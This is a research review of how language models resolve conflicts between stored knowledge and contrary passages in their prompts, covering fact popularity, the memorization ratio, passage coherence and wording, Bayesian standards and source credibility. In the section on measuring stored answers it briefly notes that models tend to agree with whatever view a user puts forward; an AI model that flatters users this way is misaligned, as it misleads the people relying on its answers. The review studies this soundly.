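# Fact popularity and evidence coherence as predictors of when language models accept contrary premises

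## What it means for a model to accept a contrary premise

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. In the process it learns facts, so it can answer many questions without being given a source. Often the prompt (the text a model reads before it answers) also contains a document, which may contradict what the model learned in training. The model could then give either answer. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and they study whether the model's answer depends on how well known the fact is, how confident the model was beforehand, how the contrary text is written, and whether another text in the prompt supports the original answer.

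In the basic experiment, researchers ask a model the same question with three different prompts. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about the capital of the Kingdom of France. The first prompt contains only the question, and the model answers Paris. The second adds a short passage according to which the capital is Néma (a town in Mauritania), the French government's website lists it as the capital, and the royal palace is there. The third contains the question, the Néma passage, and a passage about Paris, its central location and its long history as a royal seat. ChatGPT wrote both passages on the researchers' instructions.

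In this example, Paris is the stored answer, the one a model gives when it has no document to read. The text about Néma is a contrary passage, and the text about Paris is a supporting passage. A model accepts the contrary premise when it answers Néma. Many papers use "parametric memory" for what the model has stored and "counter-memory" for the contrary passage.

Accepting a contrary premise can be a mistake or a correction. One stored answer in the same dataset names Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, while the contrary passage correctly names Otto Preminger. Stored answers are often wrong. Without a document, GPT-4 missed 48.7% of the questions in the main test set, and the much smaller Llama2-7B missed 75.9%.

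### Stored knowledge and fetched documents

Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes stored knowledge as whatever training has encoded in a model's weights, the numerical values that training adjusts. This knowledge goes out of date, and updating it requires costly retraining or direct edits to the weights, which can unintentionally change other facts. These problems make retrieval-augmented generation appealing. In this approach, a search component fetches documents and places them in the prompt before the model answers. This works well when the documents are right, but Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, recall that in May 2024 a search engine advised its users to put glue in pizza sauce, based on a joke in a forum thread.

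Researchers studying a conflict must first establish that the model holds the stored answer and did not just guess it. Xie and colleagues asked each model for an answer and the background to it, and used a second program to check that the background supported the answer. They then asked again, showing the model only its own background text as evidence, and discarded the answers that changed (0.7% to 16.6%, depending on the model and the question set). In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) instead required a model to take the same side across several rewordings of the question and also reject the alternative, because models tend to agree with whatever view a user puts forward. Both filters favour firmly held answers, so these experiments may understate how easily a model gives up a weakly held one.

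How to interpret a model's answer also depends on the prompt's instructions. Xie and colleagues told their models to answer from the passage, so an answer that matches the passage shows that the model can follow the instruction, but not that the passage changed its estimate of the truth. Sun and colleagues had the model rely only on the passage in one task and only on its own knowledge in another, so the answer Néma is counted as correct only in the first. Conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge lowered accuracy in both tasks.

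### Popularity and the PopQA questions

Much of the evidence on well-known and obscure facts comes from PopQA, a question set that Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They randomly sampled facts from Wikidata, a public database that records facts as triples of subject, relationship and object. They used 16 relationships, including occupation, place of birth, director and capital, and wrote a question template for each ("Who was the director of ...?"). The resulting set has about 14,000 questions and measures popularity by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. Unlike earlier question sets, which leaned heavily towards famous subjects, PopQA includes many obscure ones.

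Popularity predicted whether a model knew the answer, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 for the strongest model tested, a version of GPT-3, and about 0.1 for the weakest. That GPT-3 version answered only 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly. Some relationships broke the pattern. Models did well on "In what country is ...?" whether or not the place was famous, most likely because the country can be guessed from the name, so a model may answer correctly without having stored the fact. The study also used a popularity threshold to decide when a system should fetch documents.

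Researchers would like to know how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. For practical reasons, Mallen and colleagues instead used page views, which measure how often people look up an article. Counting mentions means linking names to entities across billions of words, which gives noisy results, and the makers of models such as GPT-3 do not release their training text. Anyone can download page views for free. Mallen and colleagues warned that page views change over time and may not match how often people discuss an entity on the web.

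Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested how well page views stand in for how often an entity appears in a model's training text. They could count mentions directly because the developers of the OLMo models publish the full training text, 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared the counts with page views for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.755 over the five types. It was 0.10 among the rarest entities and 0.41 among the most frequent.

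Those figures need care because, for each type, the researchers sampled 5,000 entities and kept only the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. An overall correlation computed on two extremes mostly reflects the gap between them, and a correlation within a narrow band tends to be low whatever the measure. Still, page views separate famous entities from obscure ones but are nearly useless for ranking obscure entities against each other.

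Results from other checks vary widely. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between popularity and mentions in The Pile, a public training corpus, for 525 concepts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.35 between page views and mentions in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) instead compares page views with the probability a model assigns to an entity's name without context. The correlation averaged 0.70 across 22 models and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Some studies replace page views with counts of how often an entity occurs in Wikidata, but these track mentions less closely. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.26 between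 these counts and mentions in a large training corpus.

Even a perfect count of an entity's mentions would not measure how often a model was trained on a particular fact, since a famous name can appear thousands of times in the training data while the fact appears rarely. Not all studies use the same entity to measure a question's popularity. Xie and colleagues use the entity named in the question, while *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) averages the page views of the subject and the answer.

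### The memorization ratio

Most experiments summarize a model's answers with the memorization ratio, which is the number of stored answers divided by the number of stored and contrary answers together. A high ratio means that the model mostly chooses stored answers over contrary ones. Xie and colleagues gave their models three options for each question, the stored answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain". The ratio leaves out uncertain answers, so if 30 of 100 answers are stored, 60 are contrary and 10 are uncertain, it is 30 / (30 + 60) = 33%.

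The ratio excludes the ten uncertain answers. A model that gave 5 stored answers, 10 contrary ones and 85 uncertain ones would also score 33%, even though only 15 of its 100 answers were definite. Reports of the ratio should therefore include the share of uncertain answers, especially when comparing two models or two prompts. The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy, because a model can reach 33% by accepting either corrections or falsehoods.

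The ratio also misses passages that weaken an answer without overturning it. If a model's probability for Paris falls from 95% to 66%, Paris is still its most likely answer, so a count of answers shows no effect. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanovic, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the shift in the model's whole distribution over answers, building on a persuasion score from *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024). Studies that use these two kinds of measure can reach different conclusions about the same model without either being wrong.

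### Coherence, fluency, plausibility, assertiveness and truth

Papers in this field often explain acceptance by describing the passage as "coherent and convincing". That phrase covers several properties, and a passage can have some of them without the others.

Coherence is how well the parts of a passage fit each other and the answer it supports. Xie and colleagues give an example of an incoherent passage. They took a sentence about Washington, D.C., as the capital of the United States and home of the Washington Monument, and replaced the city's name with London. This word-swapped passage is grammatical and therefore fluent, but the monument still fits Washington, and ChatGPT answered Washington. In the Néma passage, the website, palace and seat of government all fit Néma. Models accepted coherent passages like this one far more readily than word-swapped ones, though the two kinds differ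 in more than coherence.

Plausibility is how well a claim fits what a reader already knows about the world. Sun and colleagues give the example of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model's stored answer is that a boulder from an asteroid impact made them, the pull of Mars's gravity is a plausible alternative and a dance party is an implausible one. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time when shown a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contrary passage and only 33.7% with a plausible one. Plausibility and coherence still overlap, because Sun and colleagues' starting definition of plausibility includes coherence, and a program that rewrites a passage to make it less plausible may also make it less coherent.

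Assertiveness is a matter of tone. "Néma is definitely the capital of France" is more assertive than "Néma is the capital of France", but both are bare assertions, meaning they state the contrary answer without supporting detail. Du and colleagues tested tone separately and found that assertive wording tended to persuade models more on yes-or-no questions but not on open ones.

Truth is independent of all of these properties. The Néma passage is fluent, coherent and assertive but false, and a clumsy, hesitant note can be correct. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) measures how convincing a paragraph is by the share of contests it wins, where each contest pairs it with a paragraph on the opposite side and the model picks an answer. This is a sound measurement, but it cannot explain why models accept some passages over others, because it defines convincing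 passages as the ones models accept.

### What an ideal reasoner would do

Whether a model gives way too easily or holds on too long depends on how far it ought to move. The usual standard is Bayes' theorem, and its most convenient form here uses odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 95% is odds of 19 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for new evidence:

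odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose that only the stored answer and the contrary one are possible, and that a contrary passage is ten times as likely to appear if the contrary answer is true than if the stored answer is. The passage then divides the odds of the stored answer by ten. A supporting passage of equal strength multiplies them by ten.

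| Stored answer before reading | After the contrary passage | After both passages |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 (99%) | 9.9 to 1 (91%) | 99 to 1 (99%) |
| 19 to 1 (95%) | 1.9 to 1 (66%) | 19 to 1 (95%) |
| 4 to 1 (80%) | 0.4 to 1 (29%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| 1 to 1 (50%) | 0.1 to 1 (9%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |

A reasoner who starts out 95% confident in the stored answer should keep it after reading the contrary passage, while one who starts at 80% should drop it, even though both give the passage the same weight. So if models resist contrary passages more on popular facts, that doesn't by itself show that they give the passages less weight. Marjanovic and colleagues suggest that the learned answer to a popular question starts with a higher probability and therefore takes more evidence to shift.

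The last column bears on a recurring claim in the literature that models show confirmation bias. Xie and colleagues applied the term to their finding that models kept their stored answers much more often when a supporting passage accompanied the contrary one. But two equally strong opposing passages cancel out, so an ideal reasoner ends with the belief it started with. A model that was 95% sure of Paris and still answers Paris after reading both has made no error. Evidence of bias would have to show more, for instance that the model gives the supporting passage more weight than an equally strong contrary one.

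Hahn and Harris (2014), psychologists who reviewed decades of research on human bias, set a similar standard for bias. They require a systematic departure from the right answer, over a broad range of cases, that reduces accuracy compared with some other available procedure. They also note that a surprising message is a reason to trust its source less, which complicates the arithmetic because readers with different starting beliefs may find the same passage stronger or weaker. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that two people who see the same data can even move further apart in their beliefs without breaking Bayes' rule. The multiplication in the table also assumes that the passages are independent, so two copies of one article should count only once.

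The harder problem is that nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a passage about Néma, and the figure of 10 to 1 is made up for the calculation. Pham and Tran work out the odds that the document is right, rather than the model, when the two disagree. Those odds depend partly on how often each is right in the given setting. A model may have good reason to defer to a document from a well-kept reference collection but not to one from an open forum, and no single prompt reveals which setting the model is in. For most experiments, then, the benchmark can give the direction in which a model should move but not how far.

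Bayesian updating is a standard for judging models, not a description of how they work. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models partly follow Bayesian norms when evidence confirms a hypothesis and depart from them when evidence counts against it or has no bearing on it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested a case where the correct size of the update is known exactly. They gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either listed one by one or as a count of heads and tails, and then showed them further tosses. For an ideal observer, the two forms are the same evidence. Judging by how much the new tosses moved their forecasts, the models gave the original 64 the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when listed and between 9 and 151 when given as a count. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first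 reasoned in writing and wrote down the counts, the weight was between 58 and 67 tosses in either form.

Some work does justify calling a departure a bias. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared models with a normative standard. When models could see their own earlier answer, they stuck to it more than the evidence warranted. The effect disappeared when the earlier answer came from another model.

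## Single passages: word-swapped text, fluent text and bare assertions

The simplest experiment on knowledge conflicts gives a model one passage that contradicts its answer and none that supports it. The results depend heavily on how the passage is produced. Some researchers change a name in an existing text, some have a model write a new text, and some state the contrary answer in a single sentence. Researchers using these different methods have reached nearly opposite conclusions about how strongly models hold to their original answers.

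### Swapping names in existing passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made contrary passages by editing real ones. They started from Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries, each paired with a passage that contains the answer. Software picked out the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a random answer of the same type from the dataset. One passage gives the date in 1917 when the United States declared war on Germany. The edited version replaced Germany with Taiwan, but the model still answered Germany when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

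Some of the models' failures reflect flaws in the edited passages. When the researchers graded a sample, the name fitted grammatically in 84% of the edited passages and 98% of the originals. A human reader picked out the intended answer in 82% of the edited passages and 91% of the originals.

Most of the experiments used T5, a Google model that writes out its answers. The researchers trained it further on Natural Questions, with one retrieved passage per question, and tested it on the edited passages. They counted only the questions that T5 had answered correctly with the original passage, but it may have read some of those answers off the passage. Later studies first ask the question without a passage, which is a better check that the model has stored the answer.

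With an edited passage, T5 rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the rest of its answers were neither. A version that the researchers trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. For the version trained on Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was:

| Test questions | Memorization ratio | Ratio after adding edited passages to the training |
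|---|---|---|
| Questions T5 had trained on | 29.5% | 2.6% |
| New questions with answers that occur in the training set | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| New questions with answers that do not occur there | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| NewsQA questions | 9.3% | 0.6% |

T5 almost never gave the original answer instead of the substitute unless the original appeared in the question set it had trained on. The results therefore mainly concern answers from a last round of training on the same kind of question, though the study is often cited as evidence that models favour what they already know. The researchers easily removed this tendency by adding edited passages to the training data. The ratio of original to substitute answers then fell to almost zero, and T5's accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose by 7 percentage points.

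Larger versions of T5 gave their learned answers more often, despite the contrary text. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest version, with 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion. For the largest versions, the ratio also rose on questions whose answers had not appeared in training.

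The quality of the search program also mattered. The researchers trained T5 on lower-ranked passages instead of the top-ranked one for each question. Lower-ranked passages contain the answer less often, and the less often the training passages contained it, the more T5 later ignored the edited passages. Training on passages that always contain the answer lowered the ratio. The researchers also tested RoBERTa, a model that can only answer by copying a stretch of the passage. It almost never gave the original answer, because the editing had removed it, but at least 15% of its answers were neither the original nor the substitute. How much these systems relied on a passage depended on how useful passages had been during training, a factor unrelated to how the contrary passage is written.

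Longpre and colleagues also tested the popularity of the substitute name, rather than that of the fact in the question. They sorted people in Wikidata into five groups by Wikipedia page views and drew a substitute from each group. T5 accepted famous substitutes more often than obscure ones when the question or its answer had appeared in training. When the answer had not appeared in training, the substitute's popularity predicted little.

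*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarizes these results by saying that the models ignored the document about 47% of the time, across seven models. Longpre and colleagues report no such average. The nearest figure in their text is 47.5%, which comes from sorting 40 answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute by cause. It is the share of those answers that T5 had made up and that appeared nowhere in the passage.

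Other models have accepted swapped names quite readily. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a system that reads many retrieved passages at once. When the researchers swapped the name in all of the passages, the memorization ratio was only 2% to 15%.

### Writing a contrary passage from scratch

Xie and colleagues suspected that earlier models had resisted contrary passages because the passages were badly made. They built new ones in five steps:

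1. The model gives its stored answer and the background to it. The researchers drop replies of "Unknown" (11% of ChatGPT's on PopQA) but keep wrong answers, because the model has stored those too.
2. A program chooses a contrary answer. If the stored answer is right, it picks an answer to another question about the same relationship, so one capital replaces another. If the stored answer is wrong, it uses the true one. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, it reverses the answer. ChatGPT then writes a passage in support.
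3. The program that checks whether the background supports the stored answer also checks the contrary passage, and both must pass. On 200 examples that the researchers checked by hand, the program was right 99% of the time.
4. The model must give the same answer again from its own background text.
5. In the test itself, the model reads the contrary passage and chooses between the stored answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain".

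These steps cut PopQA's 14,267 questions to 9,544 for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model. Because each model answered a different set of questions, comparisons between models are rougher than comparisons between passages.

For comparison, the researchers made word-swapped passages by taking the model's own background text and replacing the correct answer's name with a random name of the same type. They prompted the models to answer from the passage, but the models often gave their stored answers instead, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. With the generated passages, all eight models usually gave the contrary answer, and with high confidence. In 91.3% of 1,000 cases where Llama2-7B gave the contrary answer, it assigned that answer a probability of at least 95%.

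Swapping a name can leave clues to the original answer. When London replaces the city's name in the sentence about Washington, the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument, so a model that answers Washington may be relying on that clue as well as on its memory. The problem is worse when the starting text is the model's own background, because the model wrote it to support the stored answer and most of its details fit that answer. Automated swaps also leave smaller traces. The software behind *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a recent collection of word-swapped passages, does not update pronouns or abbreviations that refer to the replaced name.

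Models kept a few of their original answers even when given generated passages. Xie and colleagues read 50 of these cases and attributed 34 to ambiguous passages, common-sense questions, or questions that strongly suggested their own answer. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that models generally follow a contrary text but resist it more on common-sense knowledge than on scientific or factual knowledge.

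### The 96% figure

Jeripity Venkata also gives a single number for Xie and colleagues' result, reporting that models accepted a lone contrary passage about 96% of the time. Xie and colleagues show their single-passage results only in a chart and give no percentages for them in the text. The 96% appears to come from another experiment, in which the models read two contrary passages and no supporting one. ChatGPT's memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% in that experiment, so it chose the contrary answer in 96.3% of its definite answers. Other models and the other question set gave different results:

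| Model | Memorization ratio on PopQA | Memorization ratio on StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 44.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 32.1% |

The 96% figure is close to typical on PopQA but not on StrategyQA, where the ratio leaves out many uncertain answers. PaLM2 chose "Uncertain" on 22.6% of the StrategyQA questions, so it gave the contrary answer on only about 63% of them. Two passages may also persuade a model more than one does, and this experiment used human-written passages as well as ChatGPT's.

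Jeripity Venkata then subtracts the 47% from the 96% and attributes the gap of 49 percentage points to coherence. The subtraction is wrong even if both numbers are right, because 47% is a share of retained answers and 96% is a share of accepted ones. The two studies also used different models, training and ways of deciding what a model knew. The comparison within Xie and colleagues' study is better evidence, because the same models read both kinds of passage.

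Other researchers found the same general pattern, though a weaker one, in *ConflictBank* (2024), a large collection of conflicting claims and evidence. Every model's memorization ratio was below 50% when the model saw only contrary evidence.

### Is coherence the cause?

Xie and colleagues attribute the reversal to generated passages being "more coherent and convincing". But generated and word-swapped passages differ in several other ways.

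The example about the capital of France shows this. Replacing Paris with Néma in the model's background text would give a 56-word passage that calls Néma the capital once and cites no source. ChatGPT's passage has 67 words, calls Néma the capital three times and cites an official government website. A model might prefer ChatGPT's passage for its length, its repetition or its source. The swapped version would not be badly incoherent, since most of the text on Paris (a central location, a cultural and economic centre) could describe many capitals.

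Xie and colleagues also kept only the generated passages that passed a check for supporting the contrary answer, and they describe no such check for the swapped passages. The generated passages supported answers that fit the relationship in the question, while the swap used any name of the same type. For a question about a country's capital, the swap could insert a random town, which is a less likely answer than another country's capital, however well the rest of the passage is written.

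Sun and colleagues separated the effect of explanation from that of length. They took plausible contrary passages and added an explanation of why they contradict the model's view. As a control, they repeated the plain passage until it was about as long as the explained version. When models had to answer from the passage alone, explanations increased acceptance, but repetition increased it at least as much. When models had to answer from their own knowledge, explanations pulled them towards the contrary answer more than repetition did. So lengthening a passage can increase acceptance without adding any new argument, at least when the task is to follow the passage. Some of the advantage of generated passages may come from restating the answer.

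Relevance to the question could also explain why models accept a passage. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* tests edits to web pages that compete with pages supporting the opposite answer. Changes that people associate with credibility, such as adding scientific references or making the tone more objective, did not help and sometimes hurt. Models chose a page's answer more often when edits tied the text more closely to the question, even if the edit only added a sentence saying that the text was about that question. A passage that ChatGPT writes to support a particular answer is likely to stay close to the question throughout. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) varies repetition, paraphrase and directness while controlling for length, so it also tests properties other than coherence.

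An additional experiment by Longpre and colleagues comes closest to testing fit alone. They replaced answers with names of the wrong type, such as "the United Nations" for "Saint Peter" in a passage on the gates of heaven. The rest of the passage stayed the same, including its details and the number of times it mentions the answer. When a name replaced a date or a number, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those it had trained on. It accepted the substitute more often when the original answer was a person, place or organisation, and it retained few unfamiliar answers of any type. This is fair evidence that a badly fitting answer can make a model fall back on memory. But a wrong-type answer also clashes with the question, as when a person's name is given for a date, so a model could reject it regardless of how well it fits the passage.

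A direct test of coherence would keep the claim and change only the details around it. In the Washington sentence, a researcher could leave London as the supposed capital and replace the Washington Monument with the Tower of London. The length, the claim and the number of mentions would stay almost the same, but the claim would no longer clash with the monument. None of these studies made that comparison. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that his experiments don't vary coherence and that he infers its role from earlier papers. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes more cautiously that a reported preference for memory or for the document depends on how the researchers wrote the conflict, which is well supported. Coherence probably accounts for some of the difference, but nobody has measured how much.

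### The wording of a single sentence

Bare assertions are useful for studying wording because they contain few other details for the claim to fit or clash with. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts from PopQA, chose a false alternative for each, and expressed the false claim in 19 ways. These included a plain statement ("The capital of France is London"), a reminder, a rhetorical question, a report of what the speaker's brother believes, an appeal to a reference work, and a sentence in the tone an adult uses with a small child.

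The researchers tested 18 open models of 1 to 30 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, and analysed the 16 that could confirm enough of the facts. After each sentence, a model had to answer whether Paris is the capital of France and, separately, whether London is. Answering no to Paris and yes to London counted as accepting the claim, and the reverse counted as keeping the stored answer. The researchers left out all other combinations, as well as any fact that the model could not confirm beforehand. Their measure, the share of accepted claims, is 100% minus the memorization ratio.

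Six kinds of wording ranked higher for persuasiveness than chance would predict, averaged over the models: child-directed speech, commands such as "Remember that ...", formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Four ranked lower: counterfactuals, reports of someone's belief, hedged statements with words like "might", and questions. The plain statement was in neither group. Neither was the version with "definitely", so stressing certainty did not reliably make a claim more persuasive, although expressing doubt made it less so.

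Some of these effects have causes other than persuasion. "Suppose London is the capital of France" asks the model to imagine a situation, so a model that then accepts London as the capital may just be cooperating. A counterfactual such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" doesn't assert that London is the capital, so a model that ignores it has read it correctly. The difference between an appeal to authority and a report of a brother's belief is more informative, because both attribute the claim to someone else.

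The test used only yes-or-no questions. In the earlier experiments of *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, assertive wording helped on yes-or-no questions but not on open ones, so these rankings might not carry over to a model that has to name the capital itself. The rankings are also based on average ranks, which show that one wording tends to beat another but not by how much.

Du and colleagues found that most models accepted fewer false claims after being trained to follow instructions. An exception was Qwen3-8B, which accepted 18.1 percentage points more. They suggest that this training makes models attend more to the prompt, but we would expect that to increase acceptance, so the cause of the decrease is unclear.

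Larger Llama and Gemma models also accepted fewer one-sentence claims than smaller ones, while the instruction-trained Qwen models accepted most claims at every size. Xie and colleagues found that larger models resisted word-swapped passages more, and suggested that these models are better at noticing incoherence. That explanation fits one-sentence claims less well, because they contain little incoherence to notice. Stronger stored knowledge, which Du and colleagues propose, would explain both results. But *ConflictBank* found that larger models were more susceptible to contrary evidence.

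### Sources and their track records

The advantage of appeals to authority fits other recent work on credibility. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two small tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed on one detail, and each could include a source. All 13 models tended to favour a table with a source over one without. Most favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media accounts. Academic titles, age and gender had little effect. Repeating a less credible source's information could reverse the preference.

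The researchers took these invented entities from an existing dataset so that no model would have a stored answer about them. Their results therefore show how a source affects which of two texts a model follows when it has no stored answer, but not whether a government label would make it accept a false claim that contradicts a firmly stored fact.

A model can also recognise which source is more reliable without relying on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which two sources disagree and one has a better record of accuracy. They then swapped the two records and measured how often the model's choice followed the better one. The table shows this result for five models, and how often each correctly identified the source with the better record.

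| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 percentage points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

GPT-5.4 did respond to some evidence, as its choices shifted by 70.2 points depending on whether reports came from independent observations. That cue had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol. The weight a model gives to evidence can also depend on the prompt. In two Qwen models, adding a written principle for weighing sources increased the effect of the records by 39.2 and 47.2 points, compared with a prompt that only organised the evidence. Cues that persuade one model may therefore not persuade another, even when both can recognise them.

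### Do bare assertions persuade less?

The belief that bare assertions persuade less than detailed passages comes largely from an experiment with an early version of ChatGPT. Xie and colleagues gave the model a contrary passage alongside a supporting one. When they cut the contrary passage down to its answer alone, the share of contrary answers fell from 56.7% to 18.8%.

Current models usually accept a bare assertion when it stands alone. Jeripity Venkata found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each accepted more than 97% of one-sentence contrary claims about PopQA facts when nothing else was in the prompt. A longer, more coherent passage could hardly raise that rate. The result also limits conclusions about model size, since these commercial systems are presumably much larger than the open models that became more resistant as they grew. Nobody seems to have retested a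 bare answer against a full supporting passage with models of this generation, so the older finding may still hold when the two compete.

Current models may follow a text even when it does not assert the contrary fact. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna labelled facts about public figures from a text. The text overrode their stored knowledge of the person both when it stated the contrary fact and when it only implied it. Sonnet 5.5 made errors in 6% of the implied cases, but these did not lean towards the stored answer. The task was to report what the text conveys, so following the text was correct.

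Models seem to defer less to implausible passages. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was still about 31 percentage points lower with implausible contrary passages than with passages that agreed with its knowledge. Those passages were full paragraphs, while the claims about PopQA were single sentences that mostly named a wrong but possible director or author. Models may have accepted nearly all of these claims more because the claims were ordinary than because models need little persuading.

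## Popularity, confidence and changeability of the fact

Similar passages lead a model to abandon some facts but not others, and the wording of the passages can't explain the difference. Researchers therefore give a model similar passages about hundreds or thousands of facts and check which properties of the facts predict its answers. They have mostly tested how popular a fact is, how confident the model was before reading the passage, and how often the fact changes. Each of these predicts resistance to the passage in some experiments, but the relationships are mostly weak, and several could have other causes.

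### Measuring how far a passage moves a model

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* introduced two scores for this purpose. The persuasion score measures how far one passage moves a model's answers to one question. If p(a) is the probability of an answer before the passage and p(a | passage) is its probability afterwards, the score is the sum, over all possible answers, of

p(a | passage) × ln[p(a | passage) / p(a)]

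The persuasion score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's answer distributions with and without the passage. It is measured in nats and is zero when the passage changes nothing. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many passages for one question about one entity. A high susceptibility score means that the model's answer depends heavily on the passage it is given.

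The persuasion score measures how far a passage shifts a model's answer probabilities, not how likely the model is to give the contrary answer at the end. Suppose that two questions each have only two possible answers, the stored one and the contrary one. On the first question, the model starts out 90% sure of the stored answer, and a passage reduces that to 20%. The score is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36 nats. On the second, the model starts out at 50% for each answer, and a passage leaves it 95% sure of the contrary one. The score is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.5) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.49 nats. The second passage leaves the model more likely to give the contrary answer, but its score is lower because the model was less sure of the stored answer to begin with.

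The score also doesn't indicate which answer the model moved toward. If the undecided model had become 95% sure of the stored answer instead, the score would again be 0.49.

In the formal definition, p(a) is the model's average answer distribution over all the passages in the sample, not its answer to the bare question. Susceptibility equals the mutual information between passage and answer, which is how much one can learn about the answer from knowing which passage the model read. A low score does not always indicate resistance, because susceptibility would also be zero if every passage pushed the model to the same wrong answer.

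### Real and invented entities

The researchers expected models to be less susceptible on entities that appeared in their training data. They took 122 kinds of question from YAGO, a public database of facts, about topics such as capitals, official languages and highest points. For each kind, they used 50 real entities and 50 invented by GPT-4, such as a person named Udo König. They also wrote 600 one-sentence passages per kind, split equally among plain statements, assertive statements and denials. They tested six Pythia models, a family of open models with public training data, on both open and yes-or-no questions.

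In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question and 61 of the 122 kinds of yes-or-no question. The researchers suggest that for the other kinds, the model may have known little about the real entities either. The difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

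This comparison only contrasts some knowledge with none, because a model can't have a stored answer about an invented person. To test degrees of familiarity, the researchers counted how often each real entity appeared within 50 words of its answer, using about a third of the training text. The rank correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23, so the two orderings share only about 5% of their variation. Most of the relationship came from a fall in the highest susceptibility scores as the count rose. Susceptibility was mostly low for very common pairs but ranged from low to high for rare ones. Frequent exposure may therefore make a model's answer hard to change, but models don't reliably give up answers that were rare in training.

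The susceptibility score is also an imperfect measure of how models handle contradictions. Each score is an average over 600 passages, only six of which mention the entity in the question. When the question is about France's capital, nearly all the passages are about the capitals of other places. A model with no information about an invented country may repeat whatever city the passage names. Much of the gap between real and invented entities could therefore come from distraction by irrelevant names rather than from direct contradictions.

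The same experiment also produced the advantage of assertive wording on yes-or-no questions, which was largest in medium-sized models. The researchers suspect that "definitely" makes "yes" a more likely reply. Since "yes" was the original answer to every yes-or-no question, a higher score might even mean that the model had become more confident in that answer.

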